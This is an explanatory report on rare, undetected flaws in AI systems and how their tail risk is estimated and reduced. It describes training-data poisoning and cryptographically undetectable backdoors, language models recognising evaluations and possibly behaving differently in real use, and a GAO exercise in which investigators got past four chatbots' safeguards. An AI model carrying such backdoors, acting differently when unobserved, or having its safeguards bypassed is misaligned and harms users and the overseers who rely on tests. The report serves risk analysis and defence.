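# Rare undetected security flaws in advanced AI systems: how they cause extreme harm, and how that risk is recorded, estimated and reduced

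## What is a rare, undetected vulnerability, and what is tail risk?

A vulnerability, or flaw, in an AI system is a weakness that can cause harm when an attacker exploits it or ordinary use triggers it. Most advanced AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training on huge quantities of data. Companies surround the model with ordinary software, and many turn it into an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools, accounts and other programs. Any part of this system can have vulnerabilities. Some go unnoticed through every test and review, and a few of those could do very great harm the first time an attacker exploits them or heavy use triggers them. Tail risk is the risk of such rare, extreme outcomes.

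Official definitions of "vulnerability" disagree about whether an undetected flaw counts as one. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects more than a dozen definitions. The most common describes a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger, which includes accidents as well as attacks. Another, from a 2022 glossary for US national security systems, covers only "a known weakness", which would exclude undetected flaws. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, gives a broader definition in *Vulnerability*. It counts any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to break a security policy, written or unwritten, whether they come from a bug, a configuration choice or an unexpected interaction between two systems. The broader definition suits AI better, because much of what goes wrong in AI involves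 no coding error.

An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability against a system. In conventional security it is a piece of software, as in CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents*, but an exploit against a language model can be a paragraph of plain English.

An incident is a specific event, but definitions differ on whether it must involve harm. CERT/CC counts even an attempted breach of a security policy as an incident. People who study AI failures usually require harm or something close to it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of such failures, accepts alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a meaningful part. Near harm, or a near miss, is an event that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not stopped it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that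 behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that is usually not a near miss, because the system's own safeguard worked. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the border between incident and near miss among the field's unsettled questions.

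### Where a flaw can sit

Learned behaviour is the least familiar place for a vulnerability. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to make KataGo lose. It first found a way to get KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and ran the same procedure again, which found a quite different weakness, in which KataGo lets its opponent capture a large ring-shaped group of its stones. The attacking program won 1,048 games out of 1,048 against the patched KataGo playing without look-ahead search, and 1,007 out of 1,052 when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs beat the attacking program, which is bad at Go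 and wins by exploiting one weakness in KataGo.

That involved no tool, password or stray server, so a vulnerability can be in the model itself. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, remarked that "The model is not where the vulnerability is". This is probably true of most problems today, but not all of them.

The software around the model is young, and there is a great deal of it. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects of the kind that companies combine to build and run AI systems, and found 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the risks in this layer as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence". Its examples include a server that runs a model for anyone who connects,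 because nobody switched on authentication, and a configuration file on the open web that exposes an organisation's access keys.

Tools and permissions add further flaws. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a security incident in which an attacker manipulates a support chatbot into transferring control of an account. Even if the chatbot answers politely and the account software works perfectly, letting the chatbot operate that software creates a weakness. Agents also assemble tools, data sources and helper agents while they run. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed during development or testing.

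An attacker can plant a flaw in a model by slipping chosen examples into its training data, so that the model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears. NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that this misbehaviour can survive later safety training, and that the attacker can then set it off on demand.

Someone can also alter the weights directly. A reviewer can read source code line by line, but nobody can tell what a model will do just by looking at its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain learning methods and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the complete weights and training data. The proof does not cover current language models. Model files with more ordinary flaws already circulate widely. *Vulnerable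 Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models through about 21,000 references in more than 5,000 code repositories.

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief a private copy to search for existing weaknesses, unobserved and for as long as they like. The theft itself adds no new ones. Wang and colleagues needed only the ability to run KataGo's network on any input they chose, which is the sort of access a stolen copy provides.

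### Rare, undetected, severe

A vulnerability is rare when few inputs trigger it, undetected when the defender does not know of it, and severe when its use does great harm. A flaw can have some of these properties and lack others. The flaw in the server without authentication is not rare, since every visitor triggers it, but the owner may not know of it and the damage may be large. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Such text is rare but harmless. A flaw can also be rare but known, as when a developer releases a model knowing that it gives a forbidden answer once in many thousand tries.

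"Undetected" is also relative to the defender. An attacker may have known about the flaw for months.

Rarity is the property that misleads people most, because it means one thing for random use and something else for an attacker. Random use first. Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. One use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

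1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million and n is a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. A million uses contain one failure on average, but failures are unevenly spread, so some batches of a million contain two or three and about 37% contain none. At three million uses the chance reaches 95%, and a billion uses produce about a thousand failures.

Risk analysts call the number of queries, n, the exposure, and it is far smaller in testing than in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of a thousand queries has a 0.1% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in a million queries. The test will almost always find no failures, so dividing failures by queries will give an estimated failure rate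 of zero.

The formula uses the same failure probability for every query, but some queries are more likely to cause a failure than others. Jones and colleagues give each query its own elicitation probability, the chance that sampling one response to it produces a specified bad output. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

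This refinement matters because two very different systems can have the same average failure rate. In the first, every query has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. In the second, one query in a million goes wrong every time and the rest never do. Ordinary users, who send queries more or less at random, see the same failure rate from both. But an attacker has to submit a query about a million times to make the first system fail, while an attacker who has found the right query for the second only needs to send it once.

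Making the second flaw rarer changes nothing for that attacker. If one random input in a billion triggers it, a million ordinary uses have only a 0.1% chance of doing so, while the attacker who knows the input succeeds every time. KataGo's weakness fits this pattern. It survived over 15,000 GPU-days of training in which the program played against itself (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), which suggests that ordinary play seldom reaches it. An attack that exploited the weakness then worked 1,048 times in a row.

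Plenty of inputs fall between these extremes. Jones and colleagues found many queries with elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%, including requests the model refuses on most attempts. By the first formula, an attacker who submits a query 300 times, with a 1% chance of success each time, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

If someone is looking for a failure, the risk depends on how much effort it takes to find an input that triggers it. The share of inputs that trigger it is a poor guide to that effort. The first attack on KataGo took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo itself. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger that behaviour. But the prompt may be long, strange and hard to find, and NIST still sees value in testing a model against attack before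 release, since this can raise the effort required beyond what many attackers are able or willing to make.

### Expected loss and heavy tails

The OECD describes risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The simplest such function is expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 million and a 50% yearly chance of losing $2 million both give an expected loss of $1 million a year. A tenfold error in either the probability or the size of the loss makes the result wrong by a factor of ten. Two risks with the same expected loss can also have very different consequences. A company with $20 million in the bank could absorb $2 million losses for years, but a single $100 million loss would bankrupt it.

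Statisticians describe that difference with the survival function, S(x), the probability that a loss is larger than x. The tail is the part of the distribution at large x. If S(x) falls quickly as x grows, enormous losses almost never happen, but if it falls slowly, they are common enough to dominate the total, and the losses are called heavy-tailed. The table gives ten losses, in millions of dollars, at each of two imaginary companies.

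| Company | Ten losses, smallest to largest | Total | Largest loss as share of total | Average without the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 26, 27, 28, 30, 30, 31, 33, 35, 36 | 300 | 12% | 29.3 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 270 | 300 | 90% | 3.3 |

The average loss was $30 million at both companies. That was typical of A's losses, but none of B's losses came close to it. A never lost more than $100 million at once, while one of B's ten losses exceeded that amount and accounted for nearly everything B ever paid.

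Shark attacks are like company A. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, explains that a shark usually cannot attack many people at once, so the deadliest attacks make up a small share of all the deaths and injuries. Wildfires are different because one fire can burn more land than thousands of small ones combined. Downey (2023), in *Taming Black Swans*, presents evidence of long tails in earthquakes, asteroids and stock market crashes. A flaw in every copy of a popular AI system seems more like a wildfire than a shark attack, though for now this view rests more on analogy than on measured losses.

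Estimates of a rare disaster's chance and size can both be wrong when they are based on past events. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in any year, there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in ten years, and an analyst who relied on a record of those ten years would put its chance at zero. If B's $270 million loss has yet to happen, the record contains nine losses with an average of $3.3 million, and the estimate of the average loss is too low by a factor of nine.

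Fixing problems as they appear can make the record more misleading. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical insurer whose clients first prevent the fires that happen about once a year, then those that happen about once a decade. This eliminates 95% of the fires and most of the warnings, but ruinous fires remain just as likely. The example assumes that big fires have different causes from small ones. If they share a cause, preventing small fires also helps prevent big ones, but it is often hard to know in advance whether they do.

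*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability lists, which describe potential weaknesses, from incident databases, which record what actually happened. A flaw that nobody has found or used appears in neither.

Research on AI security has produced a large academic literature but relatively few documented operational incidents, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. Citing earlier studies, they explain that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and other methods that are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks on a model. The small number of documented incidents is therefore decent evidence that such attacks have been uncommon, but much weaker evidence that the flaws are few. Attackers' preferences could change quickly if finding a flaw became easier than stealing a password.

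Near misses might supply some of the missing data, since a hazard usually causes more near misses than disasters. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that near-miss data is an input to risk management under the Basel II banking framework, and that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI.

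## Why do serious flaws escape testing, and how many remain?

Testing often fails to catch dangerous flaws before release, which makes the lack of near-miss data matter more. The simplest reason is that tests cover far fewer cases than deployment does. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a program for approving loans. The bank can measure the program's accuracy on a small set of applications held out from training, but this check will miss strange behaviour on rare applications.

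Running more tests helps, but nobody can try every input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so there are 10^50 possible prompts of only ten tokens. A tester who had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26 of them. Most ten-token prompts are gibberish, but an agent's input can contain many thousands of tokens of documents, web pages and tool results, so there are also far too many sensible inputs to try.

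For many failures, but not all, an AI system treats similar inputs alike, so testing some of them indicates how it will handle the rest. Testers also deliberately search for inputs that cause failures, but a search tends to stop at the easiest weakness to find, as the first attack on the Go program KataGo did.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker who plants a backdoor deliberately makes the system respond differently to similar inputs, so a tester who does not know the trigger can find it only by chance.

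An attacker can plant a backdoor through training data, much of which developers collect from the public web. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

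The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents in the training data, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models, but this made no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger models' training data.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Whether it worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

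Gibberish is simple to teach, so a more complicated behaviour might need more documents than these experiments did. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

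In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker, survived the clean training. In the largest model, a trigger that could occur naturally in the victim's work activated the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for an odd string that the attacker would have to plant. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

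This attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, or 0.1% of the training text, while the 250 documents in the earlier study contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model still showed some effect at around 500,000 tokens, but the 92.7% figure applies to an attacker who can place a great deal of text.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Its poison made models favour one name over another, and after fine-tuning a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models ten to twenty times larger kept less than 15%. Perhaps clean training can correct a general preference because it shows up in ordinary conversation,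 but leaves a triggered response intact because the trigger never appears in the clean data. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how model size affects vulnerability.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

With enough time, a tester might find the flaws described so far by luck. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, shows that no realistic amount of testing would find some backdoors. It proves one result for testers who can only use the model and another for testers who can examine its inner workings.

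The first method applies to any model and relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest trainer builds a signature check into the model. If the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, the model gives whatever output the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves as it should. In the bank's case, a customer who had paid the trainer could change the last digits of the requested loan amount and be sure of approval. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from an honest one.

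A tester who can read the weights might spot the part of the model that does the checking. The second result covers this tester too, but only for two simple kinds of model, one of which is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. To distinguish these numbers from untampered ones, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

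"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm, one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, can detect the backdoor. The proofs assume that the underlying mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. They also apply only to backdoors that a trainer plants deliberately. Cryptography does not hide flaws that arise by accident, so the proofs give no reason to think that those flaws are impossible to find.

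*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the second result to the multi-layer networks that people use in practice to classify images. The backdoor succeeded more than 93% of the time on one standard set of images. Across all the tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is pure guesswork. The proof shows that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a copy of the clean model with random noise added to its weights, but it doesn't cover comparison with the clean model itself. The backdoor also reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points, which a buyer might notice if they knew how accurate the model should be.

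An outsider who can only poison training data is in a weaker position than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The backdoor works only if the model can learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. If it can, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule too. This helps once an attack has been discovered, but before that the defender has no triggers to learn from. Kaneko's proof is about reconstructing the rule and does not show that a defender can notice that a backdoor exists.

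### Tests that differ from real use

A test can also miss a flaw because the tested system differs slightly from the one people use. Companies update models and safeguards after testing them, customers connect models to tools the developer never tried, and a test in a simulated office involves no real customers or money.

The model itself may notice differences between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports on simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one real prompt, a classifier at the best layer of each model would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions,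 down from 11%, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its flaws may appear only in real use, which then acts like the trigger of a backdoor, though nobody planted one. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that its actions will have no consequences.

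It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The finding and the evaluator's concern could both be right, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

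Developers can check whether their tests look artificial. The company behind the model Beam measured how often it said it was in a test, both in safety evaluations and in real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives similar rates for the two, except in tests that tried to get around the model's safeguards. It adds that a model's not mentioning a test is no evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

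Some systems get no serious test. In *The systems that no one will test*, Perone (2026), a machine learning engineer, describes finding a flaw in 2020 that gave access to Brazilian federal records on more than 200 million people, including their home addresses and whether they were in witness protection. Finding it took attention to detail but no extraordinary expertise. Perone telephoned the agency responsible, which found the story hard to believe at first but then fixed the flaw quickly.

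This is one person's story about ordinary software, so it doesn't show how common such systems are. It does suggest why outsiders keep quiet. Perone had not been invited to look, and avoided talking about the discovery afterwards for fear of seeming like a hacker. Perone now worries that AI agents will soon find many flaws of this kind, while many governments, especially in poorer countries, will never have the chance to test their own systems first.

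### What a determined user can find

Ordinary users seldom test a chatbot's safeguards. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, posed as attackers and tried to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four chatbots produced feasible attack plans in under 12 hours, two for bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each chatbot's safeguards activated at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them each time with well-known methods.

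GAO later discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the company's representatives said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer redirections. The investigators still got what they wanted, even though by this count almost all the prompts were handled safely. A test that reports only the share of prompts a model handles safely can therefore be very misleading about how well the model withstands someone who keeps trying.

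GAO ran only one scenario on each chatbot, and Kevin Walsh, who directs its cybersecurity audits, said that this was not "a statistically significant sample". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, adds that the investigators did not try out every step, that some details were wrong, and that OpenAI and Google said the tests had used older models. GAO also acknowledges that the information was not new, though the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. The test is therefore good evidence that a persistent user could defeat the safeguards of all four products in spring 2026, but it does not show how often such attempts succeed.

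The companies already knew about this kind of weakness. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) had warned that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, and Anthropic has said that every safeguard the industry uses can be defeated. But a developer does not know which particular attempts will work.

### Counting flaws that nobody has found

The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch carry marks. If most do, the lake has few unmarked fish.

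Suppose that one reviewer finds 40 flaws in a system and a second reviewer, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are also on the first list. The second reviewer caught 12 of the first reviewer's 40 flaws, or 30%. If that reviewer catches 30% of all flaws, then the 30 they found are 30% of the total, which must be about 100. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. With n₁ and n₂ for the numbers that the two reviewers find and m for the number in common, the total is

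N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the second reviewer is as likely to catch a flaw the first one missed as a flaw the first one found. The table shows how much the estimate depends on how many flaws both reviewers found.

| Flaws in common | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated still unfound |
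|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 200 | 136 |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 |
| 24 | 46 | 50 | 4 |

An estimate based on the overlap between two reviewers' findings leaves out flaws that neither reviewer knows how to look for. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws, and 50 of them are of this kind. Of the other 50, the first reviewer finds 80% and the second 60%, independently of each other. They then find 40 and 30 flaws, with 0.8 × 0.6 × 50 = 24 in common. The overlap gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50, which is exactly right for the flaws they were able to find. Together they have found 46 different flaws, so the estimate implies that only four are left, but the true number is 54.

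When reviewers specialise in different parts of a system, they seldom find the same flaw, so the estimate of how many flaws remain comes out too high. Shared blind spots make it too low, which is worse for security because a low estimate encourages people to stop looking. Two AI models with similar training may well share many blind spots, in which case using one to check the other's work would make a system seem to have fewer flaws than it does.

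*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested ways to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from logs, which is the same statistical problem as estimating how many flaws remain undetected. Theodoro knew the true number and could check the estimates against it. One estimate compared the message logs with the final state of the system the agents had been working on. Its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, with another 23 runs set aside because of technical problems. A second estimate used only two message logs, which tended to lose records in the same outages, and its interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In further experiments with simulated losses, Theodoro found that the method could fail badly without any sign of trouble in its output. The lesson for flaw hunting is to make the second search as different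 from the first as possible, for instance by having one team read the code while another attacks the running system.

A related method, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next flaw reported will be new. Suppose that outside researchers send a company 200 reports, many of them duplicates, and that 30 flaws appear in exactly one report each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is 30 / 200, or 15%. Each of those 30 reports describes a flaw that the other 199 missed, so a large number of such reports suggests that more flaws remain to be found.

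That 15% can't tell us how many flaws remain, because it could come from 15 flaws that each have a 1% chance of being the next one reported, or from 150,000 flaws that each have a one-in-a-million chance. The method also assumes that the next person will search in the same way as the previous ones, which isn't true of an attacker with a new technique. Neither method measures severity, so the four flaws that remain could matter more than the 46 that the reviewers found.

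### How long flaws stay hidden

Conventional software has a longer history of such flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute, studied more than 200 exploits for vulnerabilities that were not publicly known when first found. They estimated that such an exploit and its vulnerability had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and that other people would find and disclose only about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. This low overlap suggests that a great many flaws were still to be found, unless the stockpile consisted mainly of unusually obscure ones.

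AI tools have since made the search much faster. Lichtenberg reports that VulnCheck, a security company, counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities logged in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI. Some of the flaws are old, including a group in the web programming language PHP that affects every version from the past decade. The RAND lifetimes are probably too long for flaws these tools are good at finding, and attackers can use the tools too.

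The surge shows that many flaws had gone unfound. It doesn't show how many remain, because developers keep writing new code and a count of distinct flaws leaves out duplicates. Duplicates matter because different teams should find the same flaws more and more often as fewer are left to find. Microsoft fixed 1,474 flaws in its October 2026 update and 1,094 in November's, but two months are too few to show a trend.

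These figures are for ordinary software, which includes the programs around an AI model. Weaknesses in the model's learned behaviour are harder to count, because it is often unclear whether two findings are the same flaw. Two prompts that draw out the same forbidden answer might exploit one weakness or two. Theodoro had a similar problem when matching records by what an action did instead of by an exact identifier. In one simulated setting, the 95% interval contained the true number only 40% of the time, compared with 95% with exact matching. False matches inflate the overlap, which makes the estimate of unfound flaws too low.

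## How can one flaw cause harm out of proportion to its size?

The harm a hidden flaw causes often depends less on the flaw itself than on what the system is allowed to do, how quickly it acts, how many copies are running and how long people take to notice.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah (2026) explain in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that a configuration error in the firm's new trading software had reactivated old code. The software placed orders on its own with little real-time monitoring, and by the time staff stopped it, the firm had nearly run out of capital. The losses averaged almost $10 million a minute, so stopping the software after five minutes would have limited the loss from the same error to about $49 million, if the losses built up evenly.

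### Failure, propagation and severity

Srivastava and Sah split the expected loss from each decision that an automated system makes into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the system's level of automation, A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs.

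In their example, an imaginary lender's AI system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and gets 3% of them wrong, and each error that takes effect costs $50,000. If the system works almost alone and 85% of its errors take effect, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application, or about $1.3 million a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of the errors, only 15% take effect and the loss falls to $225,000 a month, even though the system's error rate is still 3%.

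To measure the first factor, a company has to know how many decisions the system made and how many were wrong, including errors caught in time. This requires testing the system on cases with known answers or keeping logs of near misses. Public incident databases can't supply this figure because they record harmful events but not the far larger number of uneventful ones. An undetected flaw distorts this factor more than the others because a company can't count a type of failure it has never seen.

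The middle factor is easier to measure. If every wrong output does damage once the system acts on it, the factor is the share of wrong outputs that the system acts on. Srivastava and Sah score how much authority the system has, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures, and they take the highest score as A. A system that needs human approval for everything can still score high if nobody can tell when it is wrong. A company could also estimate the factor without knowing where the real flaws are, by planting harmless errors in its own system and counting how many get through. The estimate would be too low if real failures look different from the planted ones.

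Estimating severity requires records of how much damage past incidents did, on a scale that can compare, say, lost money with hours without power. If the losses are heavy-tailed, the average is hard to estimate.

The formula treats how often the system fails as independent of how automated it is. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, since a high level of automation may have discouraged Knight Capital from testing its software properly. They also point out that an agent's errors can compound over many steps before anyone notices, which would make severity depend on automation too. They have not tested the formula against data, and they estimate that a credible study would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them involving systems with little automation. Knight Capital's single loss is also not enough to work out how likely that loss was beforehand.

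### What makes a failure expensive

When a chatbot fails, it usually produces bad text, which does little harm until somebody acts on it. An agent can act on it directly, so the same flaw in the same model can lead it to move money or delete files. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Developers had designed half of the downloaded agents to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Permissions also limit the damage an agent can do directly, so one that can spend only $100 a day can't spend $1 million overnight, however bad its flaw.

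Fast systems do more damage before anyone can react, especially when the fault is discovered late. An agent that makes 100 wrong payments an hour will make 4,800 over an unattended weekend. Agents often fail silently, without a crash that would attract attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, describes agents that appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

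Even specialists can be slow to notice security incidents. After an OpenAI security test compromised another AI company's systems in summer 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. Incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may take even longer to discover because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers.

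Some harm continues after a flaw is fixed. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, but it cannot retrieve leaked medical records from everyone who has copied them. If a thief steals a model's weights, they still have the copy after the developer fixes the flaw that let them in. The developer can't update that copy, so it keeps any flaws that the developer later fixes in the original.

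### One flaw in a thousand firms

The number of places where the same flaw exists probably multiplies its harm more than any other factor. Suppose a thousand firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to a flaw in their separate systems. In a typical year, about ten firms lose a total of $10 million. Now suppose all thousand use the same system, with one flaw that has a 1% chance per year of hitting every firm at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but each year there is now a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss.

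The standard deviation measures how far the yearly total typically is from its average. For n independent firms, each with probability p of losing an amount L, it is L × √(np(1 − p)), which here is $1 million × √9.9, or about $3.1 million. With the shared flaw, it is nL × √(p(1 − p)), or about $99.5 million.

Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one event triggers claims on many policies at once. An insurer covering the thousand separate firms could set aside $30 million a year and expect to run short less than once in ten million years. To cover the firms with the shared flaw, it would need $1 billion. Taking on more customers makes losses more predictable only if the firms don't share a flaw. With 10,000 separate firms instead of 1,000, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the average loss to 10%, but with a shared flaw it stays at about ten times the average.

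Real firms fall in between. Suppose any two firms' losses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means the firms always lose together. The standard deviation is then √(1 + (n − 1)ρ) times as large as for independent firms.

| Correlation between any two firms | Average yearly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $3.1 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $10.4 million |
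| 0.1 | $10 million | $31.6 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $99.5 million |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two firms' records, yet it more than triples the standard deviation. The expected loss is the same in every row. In most decades, the firms that share the flaw will look safer than those that don't, because they will have had no losses.

### How many firms depend on the same models?

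Trout and colleagues write that three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, account for over 80% of deployments. They cite a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. In it, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, a total of 88%.

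That figure is a share of spending, not of deployments, so a few heavy users could account for much of the total, while a company running a free model on its own computers might barely register. Menlo surveyed about 500 US decision-makers on their use of AI, weighted the answers on model use by the scale of each application and checked the results against published financial figures. Menlo has invested substantially in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025).

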